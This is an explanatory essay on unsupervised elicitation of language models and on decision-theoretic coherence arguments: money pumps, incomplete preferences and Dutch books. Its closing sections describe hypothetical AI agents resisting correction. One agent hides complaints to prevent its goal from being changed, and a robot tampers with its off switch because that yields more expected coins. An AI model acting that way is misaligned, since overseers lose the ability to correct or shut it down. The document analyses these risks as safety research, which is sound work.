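Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that rules out most arbitrary labellings. In their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a model has to be able to predict each label from all the others. They give a set of labelled examples D the score

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

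Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label ("True" or "False"), and P is the probability the model assigns to that label given the other examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "True". The number α, usually between 20 and 50, sets how heavily predictability is weighted relative to contradictions.

One of their examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label these claims true or false, but only four follow the rule that opposite claims need opposite labels. Two of those four mix standards, for instance by rating both honesty and cheating as more harmless, which makes each label hard to predict from the rest. The other two rate either both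 good acts or both bad acts as more harmless. The model assigns a higher probability to the labeling that favors the good acts because of what it has learned about the word "harmless".

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long for thousands of claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
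3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on and is lower for larger falls.

The repairs are necessary because the score alone left many contradictions. With α at 50, raising the probability of one label from 90% to 95% adds about 2.7 points, which is more than a contradiction subtracts.

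Wen and colleagues used the finished labels to train or prompt Llama models, which had learned only to predict text, and compared the results with those from correct labels:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

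On the same maths problems and misconceptions, CCS reached 67% and 63%. In the blog task, five people labelled pairs of posts without contradicting themselves but were right only 60% of the time, so consistency alone did not make their labels accurate. ICM's labels were more accurate because the model had learned more than the people had about how men and women write.

ICM failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The labels matched the reader's taste no more often than chance. Nothing in the poems or the instructions could have revealed that taste, so the model based its answers on some other idea of quality. A few anchors might have helped, since someone who saw several of the preferred poems could guess the pattern.

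The contradiction rule mattered less than the method's name suggests. Removing it made results only moderately worse on the misconceptions. But on a task that compared the helpfulness of two replies, the search without the rule almost always gave every claim the same label, which made the labels highly predictable but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributed most to the results, and that simple logic served to prevent such collapses.

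They also tried the method on a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM labels to train a reward model, which then scored replies to train an assistant. On average, that assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on conversation and safety and worse on maths and code. The reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on the same 5,000 examples with human labels.

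### Stress tests

In the tasks on which ICM succeeded, correctness was prominent and every claim had a definite answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, related probes and, instead of ICM itself, a substitute that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples after reading its own earlier labels. Earlier work had found that the substitute's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

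One test added distractions to maths problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

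Lopsided data also caused trouble. The researchers wanted to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones, but in real use almost all the examples would be safe. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a malicious one, where 50% is chance. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them without labels exceeded 75%. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one, so labels from an unrelated task are not a dependable remedy.

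Finally, they mixed maths problems with political claims about what governments ought to do, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Every method that didn't use correct labels for these examples was about as confident about the politics as about the maths.

Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy examples to CCS, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no right answers to check against. Their experiments used Llama models from 2024, and some of the mixtures were artificial, but the distractions were more realistic than "Banana" and "Shed".

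### Why coherence can help

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the successes. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. ICM's score is closely related, but for that score the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

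The most coherent set of answers may not include the most likely answer to each question. In one example, a model predicts that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup is more popular on chips, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the more coherent pair.

Coherence also measures simplicity. A set of answers to which the model gives a probability of 1/2ᴮ takes about B bits to describe to someone who has the same model. Preferring short descriptions is a form of regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't simply memorise a few examples. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for every possible set of answers at once, the accuracy on all questions differs from the accuracy on N randomly chosen questions with known answers by at most

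√((2B + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

except with probability δ. Suppose that a set of answers takes 50 bits to describe and δ is 1%. With 1,000 known answers, the two accuracies are within 23 percentage points of each other, and with 10,000 they are within about 7. If the set took 500 bits, the limit with 1,000 known answers would be 71 points, which is nearly useless.

The formula gives no guarantee without the known answers, which act as anchors. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a model's pretraining text serves the same purpose in methods like ICM, and they offer a heuristic argument for this. They prove that a model closer to the process that generates the true answers gives a better worst-case guarantee, but they caution that this doesn't make coherence the best regulariser in practice. They did not compare it with other forms of regularisation.

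Their preliminary experiments also suggest that pursuing coherence too hard can backfire. A small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but individual runs peaked about halfway through, at an average of 45.9%, although picking each run's best round exaggerates the later decline. In earlier trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow set of answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the model's original state. They recommend stopping early.

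### A checklist for designers

Designers can test most of these conditions before they rely on consistency:

1. Run the checks on systems that are obviously useless, such as one that refuses everyone. If any of them passes, add a requirement that it fails.
2. Work out which other systems could pass. If the rules leave a countable set, such as thresholds or linear functions, choose anchors that tell its members apart.
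3. Get the anchors from someone who knows the system's purpose and has not worked from its specification. Vary the details that the rules treat as irrelevant.
4. Keep some known cases aside, drawn at random from real use. A system with an error rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of getting 300 of them all right.
5. If the system corrects itself by comparing its own answers, check on known cases whether its errors disappear or merely become unanimous.
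6. If a model supplies its own labels, add an irrelevant opinion to some prompts and see whether the labels follow it. Include questions that have no right answer, and use a training set as lopsided as the real cases will be.

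## Coherence arguments in decision theory

Decision theorists argue that an agent whose preferences or beliefs don't fit together can end up worse off by its own standards, whatever those standards are. This argument for coherence does not depend on testers. If it is right, a capable agent has its own reason to become coherent, and people could predict something about advanced AI systems without knowing their goals.

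### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for coherent preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one. The usual modern version has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
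- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y when the other 90% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for every other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

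The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they fit a utility function. This function, u, gives every outcome a number, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on.

To see where the utilities come from, suppose an agent prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to staying home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that the agent finds some gamble between Rome and home as good as Paris. If that gamble has a 70% chance of Rome, Paris gets a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us replace Paris with this gamble wherever it occurs, so a 50% chance of Paris is as good as a 35% chance of Rome, with home otherwise in both cases. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in this way to a chance of Rome. That chance equals the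 lottery's expected utility, so the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

People often break the independence axiom. The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous example with two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 1 million for certain | 89% chance of 1 million, 10% chance of 5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of 1 million | 10% chance of 5 million |

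Many people take the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier one in choice 2. But both options in choice 1 include an 89% chance of 1 million, and replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing turns choice 1 into choice 2. Independence therefore requires the same preference between the safer and riskier options in both choices.

The axioms do not limit what an agent may want. An agent that prefers more suffering to less can satisfy all four, because a utility function only summarises preferences. The theorem also gives no reason to obey the axioms, though money-pump arguments are meant to provide one.

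### Money pumps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor in 1955 who can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor cares more about prestige when the salaries are close and more about money when they are far apart. The professor therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, which breaks transitivity.

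Suppose the professor holds contract A and will pay 1 for any swap to a contract they prefer. A corrupt dean can then offer three swaps:

| Swap | Contract held afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | 1 |
| C for B | B | 2 |
| B for A | A | 3 |

The professor ends with contract A and 3 less, and the dean can start again.

Someone who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this. The professor can predict that, given these preferences, they would pay to swap B for A, so accepting B at the second offer would leave them with A and 3 less. They would rather keep C, so they stop after one swap, having paid 1 for a contract they preferred to the original.

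Gustafsson therefore redesigns the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The professor again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. Pay 1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

The professor reasons backwards. They would accept the third offer because they prefer C to A, so refusing the second offer means getting C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B. They prefer A to B even after paying 1, so they pay 1 to keep A, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer. A longer version of the scheme extracts over a million dollars, as long as small payments don't change the preferences.

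The argument assumes that at each step the professor considers only the options still available. Someone who could stick to a plan of refusing all three offers would lose nothing. Gustafsson argues that this kind of resolve has its own problems. He also gives money pumps against agents that violate completeness or independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. He intends the pump to show that the preferences are irrational, which is different from showing that they lose people money in practice, and he does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean.

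### One outcome under two descriptions

The professor has lost money for nothing only if the A at the end is the same outcome as the A at the start. More generally, the argument assumes that an agent values an outcome equally however someone describes it. People often don't. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

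| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will (78%) |

The two certain options are the same, and so are the two gambles. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have changed their choice with the wording (72 minus 22 is 50). A reasonable person can be cautious or take the gamble, but it is inconsistent to switch between them because of the wording. A trader could describe the programmes in terms of lives saved and charge such a person 1 to swap the gamble for the certain option, then describe them in terms of deaths and charge another 1 to swap back.

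The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his people, and failing his people to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that a rational person can have both preferences, because each description draws attention to genuine reasons that the other leaves out. The answers to the disease problem are harder to defend this way, since "200 saved" and "400 die" give the same reasons in different words.

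*Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), a commentary on Bermúdez, argues that the rule against letting descriptions affect choices presupposes the completeness axiom. If Agamemnon has no settled preference between sacrificing his daughter and failing his people, a description may tip him either way without contradicting a preference he already had.

### Telling outcomes apart

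An agent can also escape a money pump by denying that it has returned to the same outcome. If "A after a trip through C and B" is a different outcome from "A", an agent may prefer it to A and be glad to have paid for the trip. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They have spent money to end up where they started, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to visit Paris.

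In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome discusses a traveller, Maurice, who seems to have cyclic preferences. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But he would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because refusing would be cowardly. Maurice can distinguish "staying at home instead of visiting Rome" from "staying at home out of cowardice", so that his three preferences concern four different outcomes and don't form a cycle. The same method can make the usual answers to Allais's problem consistent. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million may be a worse outcome than winning nothing after a gamble that was always likely to fail.

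But without a limit on such distinctions, nobody could ever violate transitivity. The professor could say that the contract they hold at five o'clock is a different outcome from the one they held at four. Broome therefore distinguishes two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a similar rule, under which two outcomes are the same if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. He argues that rationality requires indifference between paying for A and paying for A when one could have kept it for free, so the professor can't escape the pump by pointing to that difference.

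These rules make the axioms constrain preferences again, but someone must first decide which differences matter, as with the demand to treat like cases alike. People who disagree about whether cowardice matters will also disagree about whether Maurice is coherent.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used fine distinctions to attack a common argument about AI. According to that argument, advanced systems will avoid exploitation, so they will maximise expected utility, so they will pursue goals in ways that may be dangerous. Shah pointed out that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and set

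U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then earns the highest possible score at every step, whatever it does. If it could earn more points by surviving longer, the function must also give it 0 at every step after any other action. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, although it isn't pursuing anything.

System 1, the inconsistent benefit program, also maximizes a utility function. The function assigns 1 to paying when a file is in file A's format and 1 to refusing when it is in file B's. This hides the fault, just as a tester would by treating no two files as equivalent. Coherence, like consistency, rules out nothing until someone limits which differences may matter.

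Shah does not conclude that AI systems will be harmless. He thinks people may well build systems that pursue goals, but that the axioms alone cannot support this prediction without evidence about how people build AI. If utility depends only on what the agent holds at the end, and more money is better, then the professor's three swaps are a mistake. Training often imposes a limit like this because it scores systems on results, and a system that pays to end up where it started will score badly. This gives us a good reason to expect some coherence from trained systems, but the reason depends on how they are trained.

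Grace replies that coherence depends on what an agent actually wants, not only on whether an observer can make up a utility function that fits its behaviour. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership no more useful than the original. If the program wants the user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it likes this exact sequence of purchases.

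She compares this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. An agent with conflicting preferences may likewise change its behaviour, either by reforming itself or because its designers correct it. Competition may also favour more coherent agents.

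Grace thinks changes that make an agent more coherent usually also make it pursue goals more effectively. Suppose an agent sometimes gives up ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. It is more likely to settle on a single rate of about twelve than to start valuing the exact series of trades it has already made. Grace doesn't know how strong this tendency is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also doesn't apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. She makes a reasonable case that coherence changes the odds of different behaviours, but she presents it as a set of plausible hypotheses and reports no experiments.

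Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, suggests asking whether a utility function helps to predict what a system does. The shortest program that predicts the twitching robot prints "twitch" repeatedly. Adding a model of the world and a utility function would lengthen the program without improving its predictions. By contrast, the easiest way to predict a chess program is usually to ask which move would help it win. On this view, a system has goals if describing it as a utility maximiser is the best way to predict it.

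This gives the idea of utility maximisation some content, but the best way to predict a system may depend on who is predicting. Shah replied that many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that they have goals, and those people needn't fear that their laptops will take over the world. Measuring the length of the predicting program largely avoids this problem. The measure would still be hard to use on a new system, because anyone who understood its behaviour well enough to compare the programs might already know whether it was dangerous.

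### Is there a coherence theorem?

Shah accepted that a superintelligent agent will look like a utility maximiser and denied that this tells us much. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the mathematics behind the idea. Writers on AI safety often refer to "coherence theorems", according to which an agent either acts like a maximiser of expected utility or is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems that these writers cite and found that none of them establishes this:

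| Theorem | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book theorems | Someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Any requirement on preferences between outcomes |
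| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Both of the above |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that avoid domination maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

Some critics objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour has a certain kind of coherence, and such results do exist. Thornley answered that the name doesn't matter, because every claim of this form is either false or too weak to show that capable agents maximise expected utility.

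Money-pump arguments link violations of the axioms to losses, but they rely on assumptions about how an agent chooses, so they aren't theorems about all agents. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume that preferences are complete. The case for these axioms therefore depends heavily on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

### Incomplete preferences

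An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference can persist when one option is slightly improved. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gains another dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

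No utility function fits these preferences. If we represented the lack of a preference by equal numbers, the egg alone and the egg with a dollar would both need the same number as the album. They would then have the same number as each other, although the owner prefers the egg with the dollar.

Such a person appears vulnerable to a simple money pump. They start with the egg and swap it for the album, then pay $1 to swap the album back for the egg. Neither swap goes against their preferences, and they end up with the same egg and $1 less. However, their preferences allowed these swaps without requiring them, so they could have refused either one.

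Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, which always avoids the loss. The owner may swap the egg for the album, but must then refuse the egg with a bill attached. If strict preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers, this policy never forces it to choose against a preference.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops this into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent rules out every plan it likes less than another available plan, and any plan it finds exactly as good as one it has ruled out. Among the remaining plans, it avoids any that were worse than another plan at an earlier step, and it may choose any of the rest. Petersen proves that this rule prevents both forced and merely permitted losses, provided no preference cycle includes a strict preference. The result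 also covers uncertain outcomes. If the agent follows its favourite current plan, the proof requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof doesn't need this condition if the agent predicts its own later choices.

Another worry is that an agent following the rule for long enough will behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to choose the water. When the agent meets options it did not foresee, the rule can make some later choices predictable, but Petersen proves that this effect is limited, so some gaps always remain.

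### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump with the egg fails, but has a more elaborate one. Suppose that an agent has an apple and can't compare it with an orange, even if one of them costs a few pennies. It receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The apple, at a cost of 1 penny |
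| 2 | The apple, at a cost of 2 pennies |
| 3 | The orange, free |
| 4 | The orange, at a cost of 1 penny |

If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the apple for free. Gustafsson assumes that the agent is cautious, meaning that it avoids an option that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better.

Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it might accept offer 4, since it can't compare the apple with an orange that costs a penny. Refusing offer 3 risks paying for an orange it could have had for free, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the free orange. So it would accept offer 3. At offer 2, the choice is between an apple for 2 pennies and a free orange, and it might take either. Refusing offer 1 risks paying 2 pennies for the apple instead of 1, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the apple for 1 penny. So the agent accepts offer 1 and pays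 a penny for its own apple.

Thornley's policy blocks this reasoning. An agent that has refused a free orange will not pay for one, so at offer 4 it keeps the apple. An agent that has refused the apple for 1 penny will not take it for 2. The agent can therefore refuse offer 1 without risking either of the losses that seemed to require caution.

Gustafsson objects that this policy is irrational because it takes account of options that no longer exist. By offer 4, the free orange is gone and having turned it down is a sunk cost, so the agent should consider only what it can still get. But Thornley is asking what capable AI systems will do. A system can easily keep a record of what it has refused, and using that record lets it avoid losses without ever choosing against a preference. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, this is a good reason not to infer from the threat of money pumps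 that such systems will have complete preferences. The policy does make the agent's choices depend on its history, so two agents with the same preferences and remaining options may have to choose differently.

### Reasons to complete one's preferences

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences can do better by completing them, even if nobody exploits them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. These are the values they give to three of the toppings:

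| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may be stuck with mushroom. They could agree to allow equal numbers of both changes. Each pair of changes replaces one mushroom pizza with one pepperoni pizza. John loses 1 on the first change and gains 2 on the second, while David gains 2 and loses 1, so both gain 1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system made up of such parts has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. The parts do this by choosing at random which vetoes to drop, with probabilities that leave the expected number of anchovy pizzas unchanged.

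They present this as an informal argument and list several weaknesses. For example, it requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and it assumes that neither ever accepts a worse topping in the hope of trading it for a better one. Petersen rejects the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must follow dominated strategies. John and David get stuck because they refuse every change that they don't both prefer. An agent may instead accept swaps between options that it can't compare, and could then move from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without completing its preferences. The argument therefore applies better to committees with vetoes than to agents with incomplete preferences in general.

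Incomplete preferences create difficulties when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone prefers one job to another only if it is better in both pay and prestige. One job scores 3 for pay and 0 for prestige, another scores 0 and 3, and a third scores 1 and 1. This person doesn't prefer either of the first two jobs to the third. But a coin toss between the first two averages 1.5 on both scales, so if they judge gambles by their averages, they prefer the toss to the third job. Whichever way the coin lands, they get a job they don't prefer to the third.

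A principle called Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes. An agent that gives up completeness may therefore have to give up another attractive principle.

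Another difficulty arises if a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances as the right one, plus a dollar, so it seems irrational not to prefer it. Yet however the coin landed, the choice is between the egg and the album, and adding a dollar to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent should go by the chances, so a rational agent must prefer the left box. An agent who takes the right box has not suffered the certain loss of a money pump, since they may not prefer what was in the left box to what they got.

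### Will AI avoid exploitation?

These disputes matter to AI researchers partly because Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they accept being shut down. The philosopher Adam Bales has examined a more general argument, that advanced AI will act as if maximising expected utility because it will avoid exploitation. He suspects that a money pump for completeness works in this setting, but concludes that the argument fails even if it does.

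One gap in the argument concerns continuity. Suppose an agent considers some outcome so terrible that it will always pay a penny to avoid even a tiny risk of it. The agent violates continuity, and its payments may look foolish, but each one reduces the risk, so the agent hasn't suffered a certain loss. Bales suggests that an AI designed to prevent suffering might reasonably behave like this.

He also doubts that avoiding every possible money pump would be worth the effort. Exploitable preferences are dangerous only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Most real-life exploitation uses other means, such as fraud, threats or better information, which also work against an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. Maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computing in complex situations, and developers could put the same effort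 into improving the system in other ways.

A company can be exploitable in theory and still succeed. Suppose three directors vote on options X, Y and Z. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have transitive preferences, but the board's majority votes form a cycle. Many boards still decide by majority, presumably because such cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

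Bales accepts a weaker prediction, that the pressures of development will make AI systems more like utility maximisers, especially in situations where exploitation is likely. This is close to Grace's view. Bales also agrees with Shah that we can infer little from this prediction until we know something about a system's utility function, such as whether it depends on results or on the exact sequence of the system's actions.

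### Coherent beliefs

Philosophers use similar arguments to show that credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1, should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't, and treats each credence as the fair price in dollars for a bet that pays $1 if the belief is true. If they buy both bets, they spend $1.20 and get back $1, so they lose $0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

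A Dutch book is possible if and only if someone's credences break the laws of probability. A related argument about changes of belief over time is that someone who learns that B is true must give A the credence they previously gave it on the assumption that B was true. As with the money pump, critics can reply that a person can refuse to bet. The philosopher James Joyce therefore developed an argument in 1998 based only on the accuracy of credences.

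One way to measure inaccuracy is to add up the squared differences between a person's credences and the truth, as in the Brier score but without averaging. If a person has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will stay dry, and it rains, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the score is still 0.52. Lower scores are better, and the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 in both cases. The person could therefore have known in advance that these credences would be more accurate whether or not it rained.

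The reason is geometrical. On a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The ends represent the truth if it rains and if it stays dry, and the score is the squared distance from the credences to the truth. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). The move there is at a right angle to the line, so by Pythagoras' theorem it reduces the squared distance to each end by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The same method improves any incoherent pair.

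However, this doesn't mean that every coherent pair is better than every incoherent one:

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Coherence rules out a guaranteed loss, but coherent beliefs can still be false. Someone with credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain is coherent, but if it stays dry, their score is more than three times as bad as that of the incoherent person with 0.6 in each. Only coherent pairs that put the chance of rain between about 49% and 51% score better than 0.6 and 0.6 whether or not it rains.

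A person with coherent beliefs can also lose more money than a person with incoherent ones. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a trader who knows this sells bets to both people. The incoherent person buys both bets every day and loses 0.2 a day. The coherent person will pay 0.9 for a bet on rain that is worth 0.5 on average, and so loses an average of 0.4 a day if the trader sells them only that bet.

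## Whether a coherent agent is a safer one

Coherence may protect an agent from losses by its own standards, but the people it affects may judge its actions by different standards. Some researchers want agents to be coherent because that makes them easier to predict. Others worry that a coherent agent with a wrong goal will pursue it more effectively. One proposal would deliberately leave a particular gap in an agent's preferences so that it doesn't resist being shut down.

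### The case for coherent agents

People can test an agent in only a few of the situations it will face, but if its choices are coherent, those tests are some evidence of how it will act in the others. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that trusting an agent requires confidence that its values are both reasonable and coherent. An agent could make a reasonable choice every time and still be untrustworthy, because nobody could predict its next choice from the last. They think coherent values are probably necessary for agents to act safely in situations unlike those in their training.

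Coherence also lets people hold an agent to what it says. An agent that schedules operations at a hospital might state that it puts urgency before waiting time. If it is coherent, a single case where a less urgent patient goes first shows that something is wrong, and staff can look for the cause. If its priorities shift with the wording of each file, staff can't rely on its statement to predict how it will treat the next patient.

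Owners can also measure a coherent preference and change it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected those that were plainly worse. All of them disliked risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then trained one open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely. But the models weren't fully coherent. Moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, which could change its choice if it was nearly indifferent.

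All of this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as it will later. An agent with a goal that its developers would reject has a reason to hide it, and a coherent agent would probably hide it more reliably than an erratic one.

### Coherence with a wrong goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals will share some subgoals. An agent does little to achieve its original goal once someone has switched it off or given it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent both, whatever that goal is. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a similar view.

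System 2, the benefit program with the wrong threshold, only applies its rule, so officials can correct it as soon as they notice the mistake. An agent whose goal is that nobody who earns 300 or more receives the benefit could be more dangerous. If officials planned to raise the threshold to 400, the agent could foresee that its corrected version would pay people who earn 350. Those payments would violate its current goal, so it would have a reason to stop the correction, for example by hiding complaints. An agent with muddled preferences would be less likely to carry out such a plan.

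The same reasoning can be put in numbers. A robot collects 4 coins if its operators shut it down early and 10 if they shut it down late. For the price of 1 coin, it can tamper with its off switch, which makes early shutdown less likely:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if shut down early | Coins if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7.0 |
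| Tamper with the switch | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

A robot that maximises its expected number of coins will tamper with its shutdown mechanism, even if it has no fear of death, because it calculates that tampering yields more coins on average.

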